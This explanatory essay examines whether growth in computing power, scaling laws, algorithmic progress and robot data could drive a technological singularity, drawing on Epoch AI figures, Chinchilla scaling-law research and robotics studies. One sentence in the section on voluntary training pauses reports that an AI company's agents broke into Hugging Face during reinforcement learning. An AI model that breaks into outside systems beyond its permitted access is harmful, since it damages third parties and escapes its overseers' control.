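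Scarce memory slows the growth of computing power by making chips more expensive and delaying deliveries, but it has not stopped that growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The data behind the 49 per cent trend in operations per dollar end in 2025, so scarce memory could also pull later figures below that trend.

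Chip factories take the longest to add. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024. It can expand an existing factory in about two years, mostly spent waiting for specialised machines, but a new leading-edge factory takes four to five. An older estimate, from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, is that there will be enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training runs grow fivefold each year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest will need 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030. That is within the range but above the central estimate, so factory capacity might start to limit the largest runs at about the end of the decade.

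### Moving data between chips

Some delays remain even if a company can buy every chip it wants. During training, the chips work through a batch of examples, combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic in each round but not the time messages take to cross the cluster. If a run needs 10 million updates and each takes at least one second, the run lasts at least about 116 days, however many chips the company adds.

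Erdil (2024) estimated that data movement would start to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and that they would hit a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, runs would reach the lower figure in late 2027 and the higher one in early 2032. Unlike a shortage of memory or power, the wall would stop the growth of a single run altogether, at least with current methods. Erdil suggests getting around it by making batches much larger, so that the model needs fewer updates. Whether this works depends mainly on how well models learn from very large batches.

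Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5. Using several sites makes it easier to find power and buildings, but data has to travel further between them.

### Money

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI notes that the largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain in operations per dollar, this gives 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. If investment kept growing at that pace from 2026, it would sustain only 2.5-fold growth, not fivefold, yet would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or some 8 per cent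 of world output at its present size.

Sources disagree about whether money is already the constraint. The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, based on the case of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has arranged to expand far beyond what its own profits could pay for. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which suggests that buyers had money but couldn't find enough chips.

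Epoch AI found in June 2026 that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund any further increase from borrowing, reserves or new investors, who will want to see returns. A shortage of money probably won't stop growth abruptly, but it's the hardest limit to overcome by engineering.

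### The case for a slowdown from 2027

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors will want to see the results of one stage before they pay for the next. It estimated these waits:

| Investment in compute | What the company must do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
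| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait. A simple extrapolation of OpenAI's spending put a trillion-dollar cluster at around 2030, and accounting for the longer waits moved that date to about 2035. According to the article, however, determined builders can beat these times, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

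The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar date with a different argument. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Companies had used relatively little compute for this, so they could increase the amount about tenfold before it matched what they used for learning from text, and perhaps tenfold again with the machines they had. After that, further increases require new machines. Ord's forecast covers AI progress as well as hardware, and he thinks scaling may come to matter about half as much as it did.

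A third reason is that the leading companies have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the total and keep growing a third faster than the world as a whole, they will hold about 80 per cent within five years. At that point they can grow only as fast as the chip industry.

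### The case for continued growth

Company plans, by contrast, suggest that computing power will keep growing quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, so its spending has sped up since the article on waiting times. OpenAI also expects its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. New chips should also help. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any sales by July 2026.

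Forecasters have been wrong before about how long computing power can keep growing. Before ChatGPT appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report predicting that growth in compute would slow and urging researchers to look for more efficient methods, but investment then surged.

The evidence from data centre construction is mixed. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it expects sites in Iowa and Louisiana to return the record to its trend. The Louisiana site, Meta's Hyperion, is a test of the argument about waiting times. The 2025 article gave its expected date as late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's 2026 figures show it running the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two years earlier,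 although such plans often slip.

So a complete halt looks unlikely. But if a company's training runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, it needs to double its share of new chips every year, which no company can do for long. Growth in training compute will probably slow towards the rate at which the industry can add chips, and 2027 is a reasonable guess for when this slowdown begins. If investment then levelled off too, better chips would still add compute, but far more slowly.

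### Pauses by choice

A company that has the chips may also decide not to train on them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

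Short pauses in training hardly affect the trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves a company about 6 per cent behind, while a one-year halt would leave it with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have used. The company can use its chips to serve customers in the meantime. If it kept buying chips during a long halt, though, it would build up a hardware overhang that it could use all at once when training resumed.

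### Physical limits

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that nothing grows exponentially forever, citing forecasts that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by about 2025. Operations per dollar were still rising quickly in 2025, the last year Epoch AI measured. But the paper is right that exponential growth must end, and physics allows a rough estimate of where.

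The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one erases at least 16 bits, so it must release at least 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so efficiency could improve at most about 15-million-fold. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts, its power use could also grow nearly six-million-fold before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Together, these limits put the ceiling at about 10¹⁴ times today's computing power. At 2.5-fold growth a year, computing power would reach that ceiling in about 35 years.

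Real circuits erase many more bits than the minimum, and nobody would give all the sunlight to computers, so growth would have to slow well before then. Machines that avoid erasing information could in principle get below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Even without any physical limit, exponential growth would never produce an infinite amount of computing power at a finite date. A quantity that grows fivefold a year is 5ᵗ times its starting value after t years, which is finite for every t. To reach infinity, the growth rate itself has to rise as the quantity grows. Suppose compute takes one year to double, then half a year to double again, then a quarter, and so on. The total time is

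1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is what an actual singularity requires, and that in finite systems something usually slows the growth long before then, which bends the curve into an S. AI that designs better chips might shorten the doubling time, but so far the doubling time for new computing capacity has lengthened. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when it doubled roughly every five months, and has since taken about nine months to double.

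## How much progress comes from computing power and how much from algorithms and data

More computing power can lead to a singularity only if it can be turned into better programs. The third premise of the singularity argument is that training does this, so people no longer have to invent the programs. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

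Sutton took his examples from four fields. In chess, deep search won out in 1997 over researchers' attempts to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programmers combined search with learning from games the program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat ones with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, he wrote, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, while computation kept getting cheaper. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things, and he named search and learning as two that seem to keep improving however much compute is added.

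The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main objection was that these methods move the human work rather than remove it. People still design the network, choose how to train it and label the examples. He pointed to the convolutional network, whose designers build in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in an image.

Some of Brooks's examples are out of date. Many vision systems now use the transformer, a 2017 network design that came from language processing and assumes less about images than earlier designs did. Language models need no labels for most of their training, because the next word in a text serves as the right answer. Brooks also reported that some chip designers expected the doubling time for computation on a chip to stretch from one year to twenty, but AI chip performance has kept doubling about every 2.3 years. The same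 Nvidia processors train models for text, images and games, although Brooks feared that each new problem would need its own hardware.

He was right that machines need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years, while one leading language model of 2022 was trained on several thousand times as much text. He was also right about cost, which keeps most universities out of the largest experiments, and about the power machines use. A brain runs on 20 watts, while a single H100 chip at full speed draws about 700.

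The transformer supports both men's views. It is a general method that does well with more compute, as Sutton would expect, but researchers had to invent it. Sutton allowed for this when he wrote that computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". His cases are good evidence about which methods win once compute is plentiful, but they don't show that plentiful compute produces those methods.

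### A scaling law for language models

Language models allow a more exact test, because researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and measure the error each time. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 of them at the AI company DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
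|---|---|---|
| L | Loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) | |
| N | Number of parameters in the model | |
| D | Number of tokens in the training text | |
| E | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly | 1.69 |
| A and a | Size of the error due to a limited model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
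| B and b | Size of the error due to limited text, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

To calculate the loss, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the results and drop the minus sign. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

N and D also determine the compute needed for training, which doesn't appear in the formula. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. Training therefore needs about 6 × N × D operations.

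Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the fitted values give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Suppose a company keeps the same text and makes the model ever larger. The middle term shrinks towards zero while the other two stay the same, so the loss can only fall to about 1.85. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent. The compute needed is proportional to N, so it grows without limit.

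A company does much better by increasing both parameters and text. Increasing each tenfold takes a hundred times the compute, and the formula then gives a loss of 1.81, which is lower than an infinitely large model could reach on the original text. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation goes far beyond the models that Hoffmann's team used to fit the formula, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. But the calculation still shows why compute is not enough if the text runs out.

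Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found a mistake in the constants. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots on a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had rounded its figures too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

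With the corrected constants, the loss in the example falls from about 1.97 to about 1.89. Limited text now accounts for about half of Chinchilla's avoidable error (the part above E), down from two-thirds with the original constants. The original constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

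Later work mostly supports that ratio but gives less support to the exact formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended ratio held up. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that no longer treats the effects of model size and amount of text as separate terms. On one large set of training runs, it cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds, though it did hardly better than the Chinchilla formula on the furthest extrapolations.

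Companies also deliberately depart from the ratio of twenty tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run.

### What the formula leaves out

Returns to compute diminish quickly. With the corrected constants, halving the avoidable error takes about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much text, and therefore about 49 times the compute. If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, that increase takes nearly two and a half years.

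Larger models also need more text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. If compute for the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in mid-2027. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all public text written by people totals roughly 300 trillion tokens, so companies can't follow the formula much further with new public text. They can reuse text, add images and recordings, or let models generate material. In Go, compute produced the data, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. That works less well where no rule can determine whether an answer is good.

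Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and was trained on about a fifth as much text, using roughly the same compute. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher. Hoffmann's team had also changed the procedure that adjusts the parameters, which explains some of the gain.

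Chinchilla is therefore a case of progress with almost no extra compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about the same factor, which is 3.2 in this case. They needed 400 training runs to find this better way to divide the compute.

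The constants A, B, a and b are specific to one training method and one kind of text. A better method changes them, and the formula cannot be used to predict when someone will find one. Researchers have to compare models from different years to measure how much better methods have contributed.

### Measured shares

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso collected performance and compute figures from five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute and measured how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

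| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 for each range | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

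Ten times the compute raises a chess program's rating by 242 points, which gives it an expected score of about 80 per cent against the same program without the extra compute. Gaining another 242 points takes another tenfold increase. Steady improvement in all five fields took exponential growth in compute.

The percentages don't isolate compute's contribution. If compute and software each double every year and matter equally, a line fitted to either one alone will account for all the improvement. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for compute include the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They argue that compute does cause the gains, because forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation gives a better result before they pay for a faster machine. Such tests show that compute helps, but they don't justify a figure like 88 per cent.

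Two of the five cases are weak for other reasons. The protein data come from five programs, including DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold2, which brought new methods as well as more compute. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had to drop three of the four companies they had planned to study. They also removed the downward trend that comes from drilling the easy places first, so the 85 per cent refers only to the remaining variation.

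The figure for Go is the lowest, and the field's history suggests this is because extra compute wasn't worth buying until someone found a method that could use it. In 2006 programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. Two years later one team moved its program to a supercomputer.

A cleaner test is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program, running on a single personal-computer chip from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level years before Deep Blue did so with specialised hardware. Old chess programs also play much better on new computers. Another team ran both tests on programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as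 programs from around 2000 on computers from 2019. In that field, better software helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

Nobody has done this swap for language models at full scale, since it would mean training a 2012 design with today's budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which also describes the logic experiment, uses statistics instead. It fits a version of the scaling law to the scores of 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard collections of text. In this version, each parameter and each token counts for more every year, so a later model performs better with the same resources.

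Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounted for 58 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. When Ho and colleagues divided up the improvement in predictions instead, they attributed 60 to 95 per cent to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

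These figures have several weaknesses, most of which Ho and colleagues point out. No pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Developers usually introduced better methods and bigger budgets together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The figures also don't distinguish gains from cleaner text from gains from better algorithms. The estimate covers only the initial training on text, not later training or techniques that make a finished model more useful.

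In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and other colleagues, took another approach by placing models' results on many different tests on a single scale. Its estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers and replaced one modern feature at a time with an older version. Most features saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the features combined saved only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other improvements from published work, the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small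 scale.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Suppose avoidable error falls in proportion to 1/C^0.10 with an old method and 1/C^0.12 with a new one, where C is compute, and the two perform equally at C = 1. To match the new method at a given C, the old one needs C^1.2. That is ten times as much compute at C = 100,000 and a hundred times as much at C = 10 billion, even though neither method has changed.

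Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated a gap of about 77-fold for typical large models in 2017. When they projected the curves to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, including factors of 352 from the move to transformers and 3.7 from Hoffmann's rule for dividing the budget.

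The projection extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, a few thousandths of one per cent of the size of the biggest models. It also depends on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of how much compute grows. Progress measured against the LSTM looks exponential as long as compute budgets grow, but much of it disappears when the transformer is the baseline.

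If the estimate is roughly right, a company that had kept using the LSTM would have needed at least 3,360 times as much compute to match the best methods of 2023. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is a delay of about five years. So more compute could in principle have made up for not having the transformer, but only with enough text, and the compute required would by now run into the limits on money and chips.

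### Why the shares do not add up

Progress can't be divided into a share from compute and a share from algorithms if the two multiply, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. Suppose compute grows tenfold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then rises from 1 to 30, a gain of 29. Compute alone would have added 9 and algorithms alone 2, while the remaining 18 requires both improvements.

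One way to divide the credit between a tenfold gain from compute and a threefold gain from algorithms is to average what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Starting from 1, compute adds 9 if it grows first and 27 if it grows second, an average of 18. Algorithms add 2 or 20, an average of 11. Compute then gets 18 out of 29, or 62 per cent. Economists call this average a Shapley value, and Ho and colleagues used it for their range of 60 to 95 per cent. Taking logarithms instead gives compute 68 per cent. Both methods are valid, and no fact about the machines could determine which to use.

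The split also depends on which models are compared. Ho and colleagues credited better algorithms with 41 per cent of the improvement between an early network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but with 19 per cent between the same early network and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020.

In its 2016 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked how much less progress they would have expected over the past decade if one input had improved only half as much, rather than asking them to divide the credit among inputs. In the hardware version, the cost of computing fell fivefold instead of twentyfold, about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Other versions halved the effort put into training data or the progress in algorithms.

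The answers to such questions can't settle the matter, because the survey left people to decide what counts as half as much progress. Two researchers could agree completely about what happened and still give different answers. Suppose that compute and algorithms each improved a hundredfold, for a total improvement of 10,000-fold. If either had improved only tenfold, the total would have been 1,000-fold. A researcher who thinks in totals should answer that progress would have been 90 per cent lower, while one who thinks in factors of ten should answer 25 per cent, since three of the four factors would remain.

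The claim about computing power alone depends on what happens when computing power grows but text or methods do not. Under the scaling law, if the amount of text stops growing, the loss approaches a floor, at least for methods like Chinchilla's. If the method is fixed but text keeps growing, the loss continues to fall towards E, the law's irreducible loss, though slowly and at great expense.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

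OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was much better at mathematics, programming and science questions, although Epoch AI estimated that it probably used less training compute, even with reinforcement learning included. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, but it relies on outside estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, and the models also differed in other ways.

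The main difference was that OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 mostly by scaling up the initial training on text, while for GPT-5 it relied more on reinforcement learning, which had taught its recent models to work through a problem at length before answering. This worked well in 2025 because early increases in reinforcement learning took little compute and brought large gains. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because the low-compute increases that Toby Ord described would soon run out.

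The comparison changes when it includes the compute a model uses to answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 300-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much. A company serving a billion such answers a day would use as much compute in twelve weeks as it took to train Grok 4. A model that needs less compute to train can therefore need more to use, and its test scores reflect both training compute and the compute used to answer.

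Counting only the final training run also leaves out the compute used to find the method. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work, not for the final training runs of released models. If a company trains a new model partly on an old model's answers, the new model also benefits from some of the compute used for the old one.

So GPT-5 shows that a better model does not always need a larger training run, though progress may still need more compute overall. It is also poor evidence that compute alone is enough. The hundredfold increase in compute per answer was worthwhile only because researchers had learned to train a model to reason at length, much as supercomputers became worth using for Go after 2006. This training works best where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a test.

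## What sensors and robots need besides computing power

Language models learned from text that people had written for one another and stored where computers could read it. The fourth premise of the singularity argument is that cheap sensors and more compute will let machines learn to handle objects much as they learned to handle words. This has partly happened with perception, since Moravec's vision programs improved as computers got faster, and cameras now cost very little. Action is harder to learn from recordings. A video of someone pouring tea shows where her hand went but not how hard she gripped the pot.

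Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, had similar doubts. *The Singularity*, a special report in IEEE Spectrum magazine (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), quotes him as saying that human development involved "a lot more than just the intellectual capability". He mentioned the use of fingers, and didn't see how machines would close that gap.

### Digital Gaia

Vinge, writing in the same special report, gave sensors a much larger part. He added a fifth route, Digital Gaia, to the four in his 1993 essay. In this scenario, the processors built into everyday objects form a network so effective that it counts as a superhuman being. He had summed up the idea as "The physical world awakes" in his notes for an earlier lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005). Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, listed the ingredients as networked sensors, effectors (parts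 that act on the world, such as motors or valves) and logic, spread through people's bodies and everything they make. By then he considered this "a clearcut, credible path" to the singularity.

If every pipe, valve and pump in a city could measure pressure, exchange readings with nearby parts and open or close, the network might isolate a leak before any engineer knew about it. With streets, vehicles and buildings connected too, people would see ordinary objects acting together for reasons they couldn't follow. Vinge thought this would be harder to deny than a superhuman internet, because "reality itself would wake up".

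He didn't explain how many simple devices would form a mind. In the same issue, Brooks recalled asking Google's Peter Norvig in 2007 whether the company had noticed unexpected properties emerging in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Sensors have multiplied since then, but connecting them doesn't supply the software that would make them work towards a common goal. Most of them also have little power to act. A million thermostats can detect cold rooms and turn up the heating, but they can't mend a leaking radiator. The network would need robots for that, and thermostat readings wouldn't help train a robot to use a spanner.

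### From camera images to movements

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that engineers train on data from many tasks, and often many kinds of robot, before adapting it to a particular job. The most common type in published tests takes in camera images, the current positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". It turns these into lists of numbers, relates them much as a language model relates the words in a sentence, and produces a short series of movements. Each command to an arm with seven joints and a gripper contains eight numbers, so at 50 commands a second, one second of movement takes 400 numbers. The robot carries out some or all of the movements, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

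Developers often start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet. Such a model can recognise a cup and a sink, so the robot data is needed mainly to teach it how to move. The model usually learns this by imitating recorded demonstrations. Small mistakes can then build up, because an arm that drifts a few centimetres off course may reach a position that none of the demonstrations covered, and the model's next movement is likely to be worse.

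Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, compares the possible sources of training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, discusses four:

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness | Amount, by Goldberg's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People operating robots remotely | Images matched with exact movements | Every hour of data takes an hour of someone's time | About one year in the largest reported collection |
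| Internet video | A huge variety of tasks | No forces or exact movements in three dimensions | About 35,000 years on YouTube |
| Simulation | Images and exact movements | Contact and friction are inaccurate | No fixed amount |
| Robots at work | Real objects and real consequences | Few tasks, and the robot must first be useful | 22 years from Ambi's machines |

Only simulation turns compute directly into more data. The other three depend on people, cameras or robots being in the right places.

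### How robots improve with data and compute

Driving is the best-measured case. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, trained on 447,000 hours of driving by people. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Other software had already turned the scene into a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of everything moving, so the models didn't work from camera images. From five seconds of this information, each model predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds.

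The driving models' prediction error fell smoothly as training compute increased, as it does for language models. With ten times the compute, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For a given amount of compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. If compute for such models grew fivefold a year, making the best use of it would require about twice as many examples each year.

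Because good prediction doesn't guarantee good driving, the Waymo team also gave the models control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose. This is evidence that a better-trained model drives more like a person, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the failure count doesn't separate crashes from overly timid driving.

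The improvement also began to level off. A formula with a fixed minimum error matched the results better than one in which error could keep falling towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that they had too little data, that their examples overlapped, and that the description of each scene left out too much. For example, a description limited to position, speed, direction and size wouldn't include a cyclist's glance over her shoulder, so a larger model couldn't recover it.

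Robots that handle objects are further behind. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for tests that changed the amount of data, the size of the model or the compute, and found some in only 13 per cent of them. Most of the work involved a single arm grasping or moving things. For each set of at least three results, they fitted a formula like the one for language models:

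failure rate = (A/D)ᵃ + E,

where D is the amount of data, E is the floor, and A and a are constants. To halve the part of the failure rate above the floor, developers have to multiply D by 2^(1/a). The same formula works with model size or compute in place of data.

| Input | Sets of results | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.217 | 24-fold |
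| Model size | 34 | 0.172 | 56-fold |
| Compute | 24 | 0.105 | 736-fold |

The best success rate in each set averaged 67 per cent, but factories and homes often need more than 99 per cent. Cutting failures from 33 in 100 attempts to one would take about ten million times as much data, assuming the median exponent for data and no floor on the failure rate. This extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows that simply collecting more of the same data would be a poor plan. Variety also matters. On average, halving failures took about six times as much data for familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones.

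These figures are rough. A formula with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points, so a good fit to so few points means little. All the compute results come from one paper, which varied how many times the model went through its data, and Sartor and Thompson estimated the FLOP from that. The 736-fold figure therefore roughly measures the effect of compute alone, with the demonstrations held fixed, though for only a few tasks and training methods. Sartor and Thompson also concluded that robots improve faster with scale than language models do. But they compared robots' failure rates on tasks with language models' loss, and a small drop in loss can accompany a large rise in test scores, as it did with Chinchilla.

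Robot developers have since claimed better results, few of which outsiders have checked. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported in April 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Performance improved as the company added homes to the training set, and with about 100 it approached that of a model trained in the test homes. In November the company said that a later model had also learned from people's corrections and its own practice, which more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. If the claim holds up, the better training method reduced failures by about as much as 24 times the data would have, based on the median exponent in the table.

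### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates the shortage of robot data by comparing it with the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view them. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data, which its makers had gathered in under a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. He made the same case in a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*.

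The rate doesn't have to stay the same, because many robots can collect data at once. A hundred thousand years is 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million hours. If 10,000 robots each record ten hours a day, they produce 100,000 hours a day and need

876 million ÷ 100,000 = 8,760 days,

or about 24 years. A million robots would need about three months. More compute wouldn't shorten either time, which depends only on how many robots there are and how long they work.

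The money for such a project exists. If operators earned $20 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, a small sum beside the nearly $1 trillion a year going into AI chips and data centres. But the project would also need 440,000 people for a year and a million robots. The robots would have to work in a wide range of homes and workshops, because recordings of the same task repeated over and over would fill little of the gap.

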